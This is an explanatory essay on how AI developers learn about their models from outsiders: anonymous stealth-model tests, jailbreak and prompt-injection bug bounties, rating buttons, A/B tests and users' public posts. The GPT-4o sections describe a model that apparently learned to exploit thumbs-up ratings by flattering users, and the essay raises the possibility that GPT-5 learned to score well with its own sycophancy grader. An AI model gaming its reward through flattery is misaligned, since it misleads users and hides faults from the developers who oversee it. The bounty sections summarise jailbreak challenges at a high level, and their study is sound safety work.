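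Several Chinese companies did the same in 2026. Pony Alpha, which appeared in February, processed more than 40 billion tokens on its first day. *GLM-5* reports that, with certain prompts, Pony Alpha correctly identified itself as GLM, the model family of the Beijing company Z.ai. In March, users found that Hunter Alpha was better suited to working alone on long tasks than to chatting (NDTV's *Mysterious 'Hunter Alpha' AI Goes Viral*), and Xiaomi later said the model was its own. Alibaba used a comparison site instead. Its video model HappyHorse reached first place in a blind ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and Alibaba identified itself as the developer a few days later. *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园), argues that anonymity has become a form of marketing, because programmers abroad will try a free mystery model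 even if they would ignore a launch by a company they barely know.

The largest of these tests began on 20 August 2026 with a coding model called Ox Alpha. Patrick Collison, the head of Stripe, called it "very impressive", according to *A free AI model is winning over developers* (Constantin, 2026). The programmer Ben Davis gave it 10 tasks from a software engineering benchmark and scored it above 80 percent, compared with 65 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 52 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. He warned that 10 tasks were very few. When he ran the whole benchmark, Ox Alpha was about level with GPT-5.6 Sol at a middle setting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha* (2026). A developer that collected only his first post would have overestimated its own model.

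Much of the public effort went into guessing who made Ox Alpha. One programmer sent it nine technical probes, and its responses matched those of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on six. Others suspected Xiaomi or Microsoft. On 26 August, Z.ai announced that Ox Alpha was its GLM-5.3-Flash.

Z.ai used its test of Ox Alpha mainly to learn about its computers. The test was the company's first chance to run a cluster of Chinese-made chips under heavy traffic, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026). The model processed about 23.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in a week, twice as many as its nearest competitor. A token count doesn't show how many people used the model or how often it succeeded, and the article mentions no ability or fault that Z.ai learned of from users.

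The practice has continued. In October, gen-ai.news' *OpenAI testing new "Aurora" GPT-Image model on Arena* (2026) reported that image models, apparently from OpenAI, had appeared in blind comparisons. OpenRouter's *Stealth* page has listed a model called Crouton Alpha without naming its maker.

### Who receives the prompts

People who use Arena agree that it may publish their conversations and pass them to developers, along with their votes. Arena promises to remove personal data before it shares anything, and its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026 version), lists a Google filtering service as one of its tools. Arena still advises visitors to leave out sensitive information, which is good advice because automatic filters miss things and visitors can't choose which company's model will answer. If the model has a code name, they may not learn who made it even after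 voting.

OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026), which dates from September, gives users free access to unnamed models in return for their prompts and the models' answers. If a model's listing mentions training, its developer keeps all the prompts and answers. OpenRouter replaces each user's identity with a code and forbids developers to work out who the person is. But the text can still reveal who wrote it, as Kelsey Piper found with Claude.

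Users were given conflicting terms for Ox Alpha. OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* (2026) stated that the developer kept prompts but didn't train on them. SiliconANGLE noted that OpenRouter's broader terms for anonymous models covered training, while OpenCode, a coding tool that also offered the model, advertised that the developer kept nothing. Users couldn't check, because they didn't know who the developer was. Some companies may have sent code that they would have withheld had they known it was Z.ai, which the US government had put on a trade restriction list in January 2025 under its former name, Zhipu AI.

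The September licence also forbids users to get around a model's safety measures or to publish "confidential technical information regarding the performance" of these models. Someone who finds a way past the safeguards has already broken the terms, so they have good reason not to tell anyone.

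## Paying outsiders to report problems

In a bug bounty, a developer lets outsiders attack its product within limits, for example by looking for ways past a model's safeguards, and pays for reports of the attacks that work. Google has run bounties for its software since 2010, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Bounties also help keep discoveries from getting lost, because finders have to write them down, send them in and show how to reproduce them.

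### From scope to payment

The developer first defines the scope, meaning which kinds of fault in which products it will pay people to report. The scope can be very narrow. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered one model in one product, the desktop version of the coding tool Codex. The only task was to find a single prompt that made the model answer five biosafety questions.

Developers also have to decide who can take part. An open programme attracts more people and more varied methods, while a closed one leaves staff with fewer reports to answer. Anthropic said it limited a May 2025 bounty to invited participants so that it could give them timely feedback (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). Secrecy is another reason to keep a programme closed. OpenAI (2026) asks applicants to its current biology bounty for their affiliation and experience,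 and has them sign a confidentiality agreement. These restrictions make dangerous answers less likely to spread, but they also keep the findings from other researchers.

Participants need a safe harbour, a promise that the developer won't take legal action against people who test in good faith and within the rules. HackerOne, which hosts bounties for many companies, has a standard promise that it calls the "gold standard". According to HackerOne's record, this promise covered the disclosure programme that Anthropic (2026) folded into its main bug bounty in May. The record's entry for a separate AI safe harbour is blank. A developer can't waive other companies' rights, so OpenAI (2026) requires people who test how its agents connect to outside tools to obey the terms of whoever runs those tools.

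The rules also have to define success, which is harder for a model than for most software because the same attack may work on one try and fail on the next. For attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's agent, OpenAI requires a success rate of at least 50 percent. A reporter who makes only ten attempts can easily misjudge the rate, since an attack with a true rate of 30 percent has about a 15 percent chance of working at least five times in ten. The threshold also excludes some attacks that matter. An attack that works 10 percent of the time would hijack about 1,000 of the 10,000 agents that encountered it.

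Grading can go wrong too. In a public challenge described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Claude graded the answers by comparing them with those of a model without safeguards. Claude refused to grade about 1 percent of submissions, and 10 percent of those for one question. Most participants reran the grader, but Anthropic later regraded submissions from the two people who had fallen one question short.

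Staff then check that each report is valid and new, and judge how serious it is. In mid-2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are working on it too. Staff score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, which staff may raise but not lower.

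If the jailbreak lets an attacker do no more than existing tools allow, the scoring stops there and the report counts as informational. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it got a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

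After that, the developer pays the reporter, fixes the problem and decides how much to publish. The fix may be a software patch, but for a jailbreak it often means training a new classifier, an AI system that detects and blocks dangerous prompts and answers.

### How scope decides what a developer learns

OpenAI's first bounty, which opened in April 2023, pays people who report security vulnerabilities in its products. By March 2026 it had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine, or about 12 a month. OpenAI learns a lot about its software from these reports, but probably little about what its models can do.

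When Google (2023) extended its bounties to AI, it excluded harm that people could already cause with other tools, such as finding a flaw that ordinary code scanners would also find. Its dedicated AI programme, which opened in October 2025, excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that the model reads) and alignment issues. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the top reward goes to attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product. Google can therefore still pay for a prompt injection that causes such damage, but not for strange model behaviour alone.

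Google wants people to report such behaviour through the feedback function in its products. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explain that this function records the model version and the user's context, which the safety teams need to diagnose the problem. They add that fixing it takes long-term training of the whole model. This is a sensible reason to send the reports to a different team, but it doesn't explain why Google shouldn't pay the people who write them.

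Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further by paying outsiders to report failures of their safeguards. In summer 2024 Anthropic expanded its private bounty to cover universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI followed with its biology bounties. In March 2026 OpenAI added a public safety bounty for problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. It covers hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information about the model's reasoning, and ways to evade account bans. The programme excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI runs private campaigns for some of them.

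All these programmes pay for reports of things the developer was trying to prevent. None sets out a reward for finding that a model can do a useful task nobody knew it could do.

### What the bounties have found

Anthropic has published the most detailed results. In 2024 it asked outsiders to find one jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by prototype classifiers, answer ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, for a reward of up to $15,000, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost a lot to run.

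Anthropic built a more practical version and let the public attack it from 3 to 10 February 2025, this time with eight questions. The 339 participants put in about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000, including $25,000 for two who hadn't won either of the advertised prizes.

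It would be easy to conclude that the first system was stronger, but the figures don't show this. If people find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, the chance that they find none in 3,000 hours is

e^(−3,000/3,700) ≈ 0.44.

This assumes that success is equally likely in every hour, but all four successes came late, which suggests that participants learned as they went. A week-long challenge is therefore weak evidence about attackers who have months. The challenge also made some things easier than they would be for a criminal, because participants learned at once whether an answer was good enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

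The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that the 2024 bounty was only for a universal jailbreak, because one that worked on some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. The public challenge gives his view some support, since all 339 people in Anthropic's count passed the first question but only four passed the last. A developer that publishes only how many people passed the last question makes its safeguards look better than they are. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that worked on all ten of its questions, but also $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten with several different prompts.

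Much less is public about the later programmes. Anthropic's bounty of May 2025 offered up to $25,000 and led to another for Claude Opus 4. In mid-2026 the company began taking reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne. OpenAI made its biology bounty a permanent private programme in July 2026 and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Neither company seems to have published how many people took part in these programmes or in OpenAI's safety bounty, or what they found. OpenAI may have raised the reward because universal jailbreaks had become harder to find, or only because it wanted more applicants.

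In the first year of its AI bounties, Google received over 150 reports and paid more than $55,000 (Google, 2025). One report in six led to "key improvements", or about 25 improvements at roughly $2,200 each. Researchers earn more at Google's live hacking events. One event on language models drew 35 reports and cost Google more than $87,000. Another, in Tokyo in April 2025, drew over 70 reports and paid more than $400,000 in rewards, or about $5,700 a report.

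The totals are harder to reconcile. Kotsovinos and Flynn put Google's AI payouts up to October 2025 at "over $430,000", yet the three sums above come to about $540,000. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* gives $890,000 as the AI programme's payouts for that year. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* attributes only $350,000 to the programme itself and gives $890,000 as the total for AI. By either count, Google has bought a lot of information about AI security. One of the reports it highlights is about extracting private data from Bard, its chatbot at the time. That is useful, but Google can learn little from it about new capabilities in its models.

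### Reporting a new ability under OpenAI's rules

Kelsey Piper's discovery that Claude could recognise her writing was surprising, but it wasn't a security flaw. A user might find the same ability in a new ChatGPT model and report it to OpenAI's safety bounty under the rules of March 2026.

The report doesn't fit the listed categories. The user worked in an ordinary chat, so no agent did anything harmful. The model revealed a person's name rather than OpenAI's own information, and nobody evaded an account ban. The exclusion of jailbreaks doesn't apply either, because the user only asked who wrote the text.

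That leaves a clause under which OpenAI may pay for other flaws case by case. The flaw must open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The user could argue the first point well, since an employer might use the model to identify the author of an anonymous review. The second is much harder to argue, because the ability probably comes from everything the model has learned about how people write, so there is no single fault to repair. OpenAI could train the model to decline such questions, but people might get around that by rewording them, so the user would most likely not be paid.

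They might have a chance of a reward if they presented the same ability differently, for example by having ChatGPT's agent collect a company's anonymous reviews and match each one to an employee. OpenAI accepts reports of potentially harmful agent actions that aren't on its list, if the harm is plausible and material. This approach wouldn't work for someone in Liam Price's position, with a proof of an Erdős problem, because a proof harms nobody.

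Anthropic lists an email address, separate from its bounties, where Claude users can send safety concerns. Piper's finding would fit there, although the company doesn't mention paying for such reports.

A developer could offer a bounty for discovering a model's new abilities if it had a suitable test for success. It might pay outsiders who show a model doing a task that the system card doesn't mention and the previous model couldn't do, as long as staff could repeat the result in most of ten fresh chats. Anthropic's severity scale already requires staff to compare a model's output with what existing tools can do, though only for jailbreaks. The difficulty would be that many people wrongly believe a model has done something new, as even Barreto and Price once did.

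### A general system for reporting flaws

Longpre and colleagues argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that flaw reporting in AI lags far behind that in software security. They want researchers to use a standard report to make flaws easier to reproduce and triage. They also want developers to accept reports on a broad range of flaws and give those who submit them a safe harbour. Since a jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on another's, they call for a shared system to pass reports to everyone affected.

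Parts of this system exist. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, announced plans in 2026 to share information with more organisations outside its membership. Companies also report flaws to each other, as Amazon did in mid-2026 when it told Anthropic about a way to bypass Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* states that the technique only gave access to routine defensive work, and that a new classifier blocks it more than 99 percent of the time. A company like Amazon probably doesn't need a standard form to get Anthropic's attention, but a student who found the same technique might need one.

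A broader system could attract more worthless reports. Poireault (2026) reports in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* that on 1 October 2026 Google suspended its bounty for open-source software until 2027 because of a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google kept its AI bounty open and continued to accept reports of supply-chain problems in its open-source software. A standard form won't stop invalid automated submissions, since a language model can fill in a form as easily as it can write an email. Rewards probably attract many of these submissions, so a developer could accept a broad range of reports but pay only for a few serious kinds. It could also automatically rerun a reporter's prompts a hundred times before anyone reads the report. That would filter out claims that don't reproduce, but people would still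 have to judge whether the rest were new or important.

Bounties usually don't pay for problems the developer already knows about, so the tenth person to report a flaw gets nothing. But ten independent reports are good evidence that the flaw is easy to find, which is one of the things Anthropic scores. A developer that discards duplicate reports loses this information. It could count them and send each reporter a short acknowledgement, which takes little effort and may encourage them to report again.

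The hardest objection to answer is that sharing a flaw can spread it. Researchers usually give software companies time to fix a vulnerability before publishing it, but Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that some jailbreaks exploit a basic capability of the model and will take a long time to fix. If several developers have the same flaw, each one that receives the details could leak them, but the users of any developer that doesn't receive them stay exposed to anyone who finds the flaw independently. A reasonable compromise is to tell the affected developers what kind of harm is involved and how severe it is, and to give the working prompt only to the staff who will test their own model against it.

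## Ratings, interviews and live comparison tests

Rating buttons, report forms and comparison tests on live traffic reach far more people than bounties do, since anyone who chats with a model can rate its answers. But they require much less effort from each person, so the developer usually learns less from each one.

### What a click gives the developer

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have buttons for marking an answer as good or bad. A user has to notice that an answer is unusual and choose to click. Gemini users can then pick a reason, write a comment and attach files, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*.

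A developer can't learn much from a thumbs-up alone, but it also receives the conversation the user rated. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's ID before using it, and may train on it. If Gemini users send feedback while the setting that saves their activity is off, Google receives the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploads and material from connected apps. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* adds that people review this material and that Google keeps it for up to three years.

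A click can therefore override the user's earlier privacy choice. This lets the developer see conversations it otherwise couldn't, but someone who has just had help with a confidential document has good reason not to click.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, a short survey asks how a session is going and stores only the rating, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. A second question may then ask for the transcript. If the user agrees, Anthropic keeps the transcript for up to six months and can't train its models on it. The tool's feedback command sends Anthropic the full conversation, including code, which the company keeps for five years.

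Business customers send much less feedback. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, the owner of an API account has to switch feedback on before staff get a thumbs-down button in the Playground, a web page for trying out prompts. OpenAI doesn't mention a thumbs-up button there, so engineers may have no button for reporting that a prompt works surprisingly well.

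Users can submit more general complaints through forms. Gemini's form takes a written description and an optional screenshot. OpenAI also runs a developer forum, where it receives only what people choose to write. In one post, *Early ChatGPT user using AI in real small businesses*, a user offers to test new tools and complains that many early users "feel forgotten". This person could probably describe uses that OpenAI has never tested, but someone at the company would have to reply first.

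### Comparing versions on live traffic

In an A/B test, the developer gives a new version of a model to a random share of users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Users don't have to notice the test, and they give no separate permission for it. The developer relies on its general terms instead. Google's notice, for example, lists measuring performance among the uses of people's data. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

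Because each user gets a version at random, a clear difference between two large groups almost certainly comes from the model. But the developer may not know what people are responding to. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2024 update to GPT-4o that users tended to prefer, although the company couldn't say exactly how the answers had changed.

Users' preferences can also conflict with getting the best results from a model. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at two settings because people preferred faster answers. That may suit most users, but those with very hard problems might get worse results, which would hardly affect the average. OpenAI also mistakenly shortened the thinking time at a longer setting and restored it only on 4 February. It is unclear whether users or staff discovered the error.

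### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Engineers made many versions and put the few that scored best on intelligence and safety into A/B tests. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that users preferred the answers of one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. HH also generally did well in offline tests, which run a model on a fixed set of prompts.

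The warning came from OpenAI's "vibe check", in which experienced employees chat with a model before it launches. Some of them felt that HH was slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Employees created a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy, meaning its tendency to flatter and agree. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers worried more about tone and style. By both accounts, the company launched HH because of its good results with users. Its launch process included no test for sycophancy, although its rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy and Anthropic had built such a test in 2022.

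The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged more serious behaviour, such as validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

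The previous version, released in late March, was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't roll back further because it wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. They also describe an earlier sign of trouble. In March, Sam Altman and other leaders received a stream of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked some of his staff to look into it. These users weren't complaining, and many of them would presumably have given the model a thumbs-up.

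### How ratings helped cause the fault and hide it

In one stage of training, OpenAI has a model write answers to many prompts, scores them with several reward signals and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

A simple example with invented scores shows how an extra signal can change the result. A frank answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.5 from the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal counts for a fifth of the total, the frank answer wins:

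0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74
0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

If it counts for two fifths, the flattering answer wins 0.72 to 0.68. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, although nobody at the company asked for it.

In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

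In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict people's clicks and that GPT-4o learned to exploit it. He also cites the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. With thumbs ratings, the same person does both. An outsider might mark down an answer for praising a bad business plan, but the person who wrote the plan may well enjoy the praise.

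The A/B test was poorly suited to exposing the fault because it also used thumbs-up ratings. A model that has learned to get more of them will do well in a test that counts them, even if its answers have become worse. The result may still have been accurate, though. The users who complained loudly weren't a random sample, so perhaps most people who tried HH did like it.

OpenAI already had a reason to be careful with the other measure, whether users return daily. In autumn 2024 it worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and a month-long study of 981 people. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Frequent visits are therefore poor evidence that a model is doing someone good. The finding doesn't prove that heavy use harmed people, because lonely people may chat more.

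Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule its testers' vibe checks. He is probably right about this launch. It is harder to judge whether vibe checks should generally take priority, since OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine. If they dislike half of all updates, their unease is a reason to investigate but not enough to cancel a launch.

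### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches, and did so for GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the main model a sycophancy score of 0.052 on fixed prompts, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, OpenAI also checked a random sample of answers and found sycophancy 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users. This is a much better use of an A/B test because it measures sycophancy directly, whether or not users mind it. However, OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and doesn't say whether the same grader produced the test results. If so, GPT-5 may partly have learned to score well with the grader, much as GPT-4o had learned to please users.

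OpenAI admitted that its research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of its launch process. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October update, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80 percent.

OpenAI only partly kept another promise, to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Its notes on a voice update in June 2025 list limitations, including odd sounds that resemble adverts or background music. But its four notes on updates to its fast Instant models between February and May 2026 describe improvements in tone and style and mention no limitations.

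Some of the other commitments are hard to check from outside. OpenAI said it would block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good, but it doesn't seem to have named a launch it blocked for this reason. It also doesn't seem to have announced the opt-in alpha phase it proposed. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI tests ChatGPT agent upgrades powered by new alpha models* reports that a list of "alpha models" appeared in ChatGPT in September 2025, apparently by accident.

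OpenAI had also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that the company has changed how it uses feedback, without giving details, and that it still pays attention to whether people return. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT sent staff a memo in October 2025 stating a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year. Such a target must make it hard to reject a version that brings people back more often.

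A developer can also catch a bad update without asking users what they think. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags.

### Asking for more than a click

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also published Evals, free software for testing language models, and invited users to submit tests that its models failed. A submission contained prompts and a way to score the answers, so it was far more useful than a thumbs-down because OpenAI could run it again on later models. But writing a test also took much more work, and most people who run into a fault while writing an email won't do it.

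OpenAI now has a similar arrangement for API customers. If customers agree to share their own tests, OpenAI runs the tests free up to seven times a week and may use them to measure its models and inform future training. These tests could reveal new abilities as well as faults. If a test has failed on every model for a year and then passes, OpenAI has a dated record of the change and the prompts to reproduce it.

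Interviews suit people who would never write a test, and an interviewer can ask follow-up questions. Anthropic has automated them with Anthropic Interviewer, a tool that runs on Claude. Its first study, in December 2025, covered 1,250 professionals: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 creative workers. About 81,000 Claude users took part in a larger round that began the same month. The published results are mostly about how people use AI and what they hope for and fear from it. Anthropic doesn't seem to have said that the interviews revealed a model ability the company didn't know about.

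That could change under the terms for sessions since 23 March 2026. Anthropic may now combine people's responses with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude, and may compare the same person's responses across studies. If several accountants mentioned that Claude now handles a kind of reconciliation it used to get wrong, Anthropic could check whether the summaries show more people bringing it that task. But the tool isn't available in Anthropic's commercial products, so it would miss accountants who use Claude only through their employer's account.

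### Why delighted users seldom file a report

Complaints reach a developer more easily than discoveries do. A frustrated user wants something fixed, and even one who never clicks a rating button may leave signs of annoyance that the developer can search for automatically. A user who is delighted by a new ability already has what they wanted, so they have less reason to report it. They probably haven't read the system card, so they don't know that it omits the ability, and they may not think to describe a success on a form for reporting problems.

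Users who discover something with a model might click thumbs-up, but the rating measures only their satisfaction. It looks the same whether the model has solved an open problem or written a nice birthday poem. If one thumbs-up in 100,000 follows a discovery, staff who read 1,000 randomly chosen thumbs-up conversations have about a 1 percent chance of seeing a discovery.

A developer could improve those odds by occasionally asking people who click thumbs-up whether the model did something they hadn't thought it could do. Liam Price might have said yes. Many people would also say yes about abilities the developer has known of for years, but staff would still have a much shorter list to check, and the users' comments might explain what surprised them.

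## Following what users post in public

Someone who would never fill in a developer's form may post the same complaint or screenshot on X or Reddit, where other people will react to it. Employees of AI companies read these posts, reply to some, ask for examples and pass on any posts that seem worth investigating.

### Who does the reading

The best public evidence comes from Anthropic. In spring 2026 many programmers complained that its coding tool, Claude Code, had got worse, and Boris Cherny, who leads the product, replied to them online. Fortune (2026) reported on 14 April that the company had declined to comment on the record when the magazine asked about the complaints. Anthropic has since opened an account on X, ClaudeDevs, which it describes as a place to explain product decisions, and it posts the same updates on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. It is unclear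 who reads the replies or how a complaint on X reaches an engineer.

The evidence for OpenAI is more indirect. Sheahan had AI models look for faults in conversation logs and found that the results matched feedback on social media, such as comments that GPT-5 seemed less warm than GPT-4o. So someone at OpenAI had at least a general idea of what people were posting. Neither company seems to have published how many employees follow public posts or how many of their leads turn out to be right. What the companies learn this way may depend largely on which employees happen to spend time on X.

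### Three bugs in Claude

On 5 August 2025 a bug began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. At its worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Two more bugs followed in late August. A configuration error put odd characters or broken code into answers from Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. A fault in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

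By late August, developers were sharing examples of bad answers from Claude on Reddit, X and YouTube. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic's internal checks at first missed the faults, which the team identified only after numerous user reports. The company opened an incident in the first week of September, about four weeks after the first bug appeared. On 9 September it announced two fixes and thanked users for "detailed community reports" (Anthropic, *Model output quality*, 2025). It published a full postmortem on 17 September.

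Some users had suspected Anthropic of secretly throttling Claude or swapping the model. Anthropic replied that it never reduces quality because of demand. If that is true, the users were right that the answers had got worse but wrong about the reason. This is probably common, because people who post can see a model's answers but not how the company runs it.

The bugs were hard to find partly because they overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware. Sorting complaints by symptom can help. Suppose about 400 people a week complain that a model has got worse, whether or not it has. If they complain independently, the total will typically vary by about 20, the square root of 400, so a bug that adds 20 complaints won't stand out. But if all 20 mention odd characters, and normally only one complaint a week does, the bug is obvious. Real totals vary more than this because people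 imitate each other, which makes them even less reliable.

Privacy may have slowed the investigation too. Anthropic promised better tools for debugging what the community reports without sacrificing users' privacy, which suggests that its engineers couldn't simply open the conversations people were complaining about. Public posts usually don't include the log. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, was more struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of software individually. He has a point about the compiler, but more unit tests wouldn't necessarily have revealed how three separate faults looked to users.

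### Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic had a similar experience with Claude Code the next spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default effort setting, which influences how long Claude thinks, from high to medium. Some users had complained that the tool thought for so long that it seemed frozen. Others then complained that it had become less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
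- On 26 March it released an update that was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it delete the reasoning at every later turn as well, so Claude kept forgetting why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it told Claude to write less between steps and in its final answers. A broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

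At first, neither Anthropic's tests nor its employees' use of the tool reproduced the problems. Two unrelated experiments made the memory bug harder to find. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other changed how the tool displayed Claude's thinking, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact version the public gets. It credits the fixes to people who used the feedback command or posted "specific, reproducible examples online".

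Cherny had told users that Anthropic lowered the effort setting because people complained that Claude used too many tokens. That explained one of the three changes, but not why Claude had become forgetful. A developer that already has a good explanation for some complaints may be slower to look for a second cause. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 April that some customers felt "gaslit" by the company's responses and that others said they had cancelled their subscriptions. People who think a developer will dismiss their complaints have little reason to write up the next fault carefully.

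### Finding a photo's location with o3

When users post about a new ability, the developer may already have known about it. OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models on 16 April 2025. By the next day, people were posting about how well o3 could work out where a photo was taken, according to TechSpot. They gave it selfies and restaurant menus and told it to imagine it was playing GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess locations from Google Street View images. Later that month, Kelsey Piper posted a picture of a beach that o3 had correctly identified as Marina State Beach in California.

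Commenters suspected that o3 had read hidden data in the file or remembered where Piper lived. Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* describes a more careful test. The blogger used mostly old personal photos that weren't online, removed the hidden data by taking screenshots, and flipped the images. o3 recognised a patch of rocks near Gorak Shep in Nepal, but it mistook a house in Michigan for one in Minnesota, and a close-up of the lawn for grass in the Pacific Northwest.

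OpenAI's earlier publications suggest how much of this was news to the company. In its 2023 system card for GPT-4V, OpenAI reported testing whether the model could tell where photos were taken. It found that the model usually couldn't get more precise than the city, and warned that the ability could expose people who didn't want to be found. The system card for o3 (OpenAI, 2025) reports tests of whether the model would identify people in photos, but none of whether it could tell where the photos were taken. OpenAI does warn there that its capability tests give only a lower bound on what the models can do.

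OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025), published on launch day, explains that the new models can crop, zoom and rotate a picture while they reason about it, and can combine this with web searches. These abilities would help find where a photo was taken, although the text of the post doesn't mention this use. Manual do Usuário's *ChatGPT can guess the location of photos* reports that one of the examples in OpenAI's launch announcement seems to have started the craze for using the models this way.

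OpenAI's reply to the press, which PetaPixel quotes, is less informative. OpenAI said that visual reasoning could help with accessibility, research and emergency response, that it had trained its models to refuse requests for private information, and that it monitors for abuse. It could have written this whether or not it knew about the ability before users posted about it. Material a developer published before the posts is much better evidence of what it knew.

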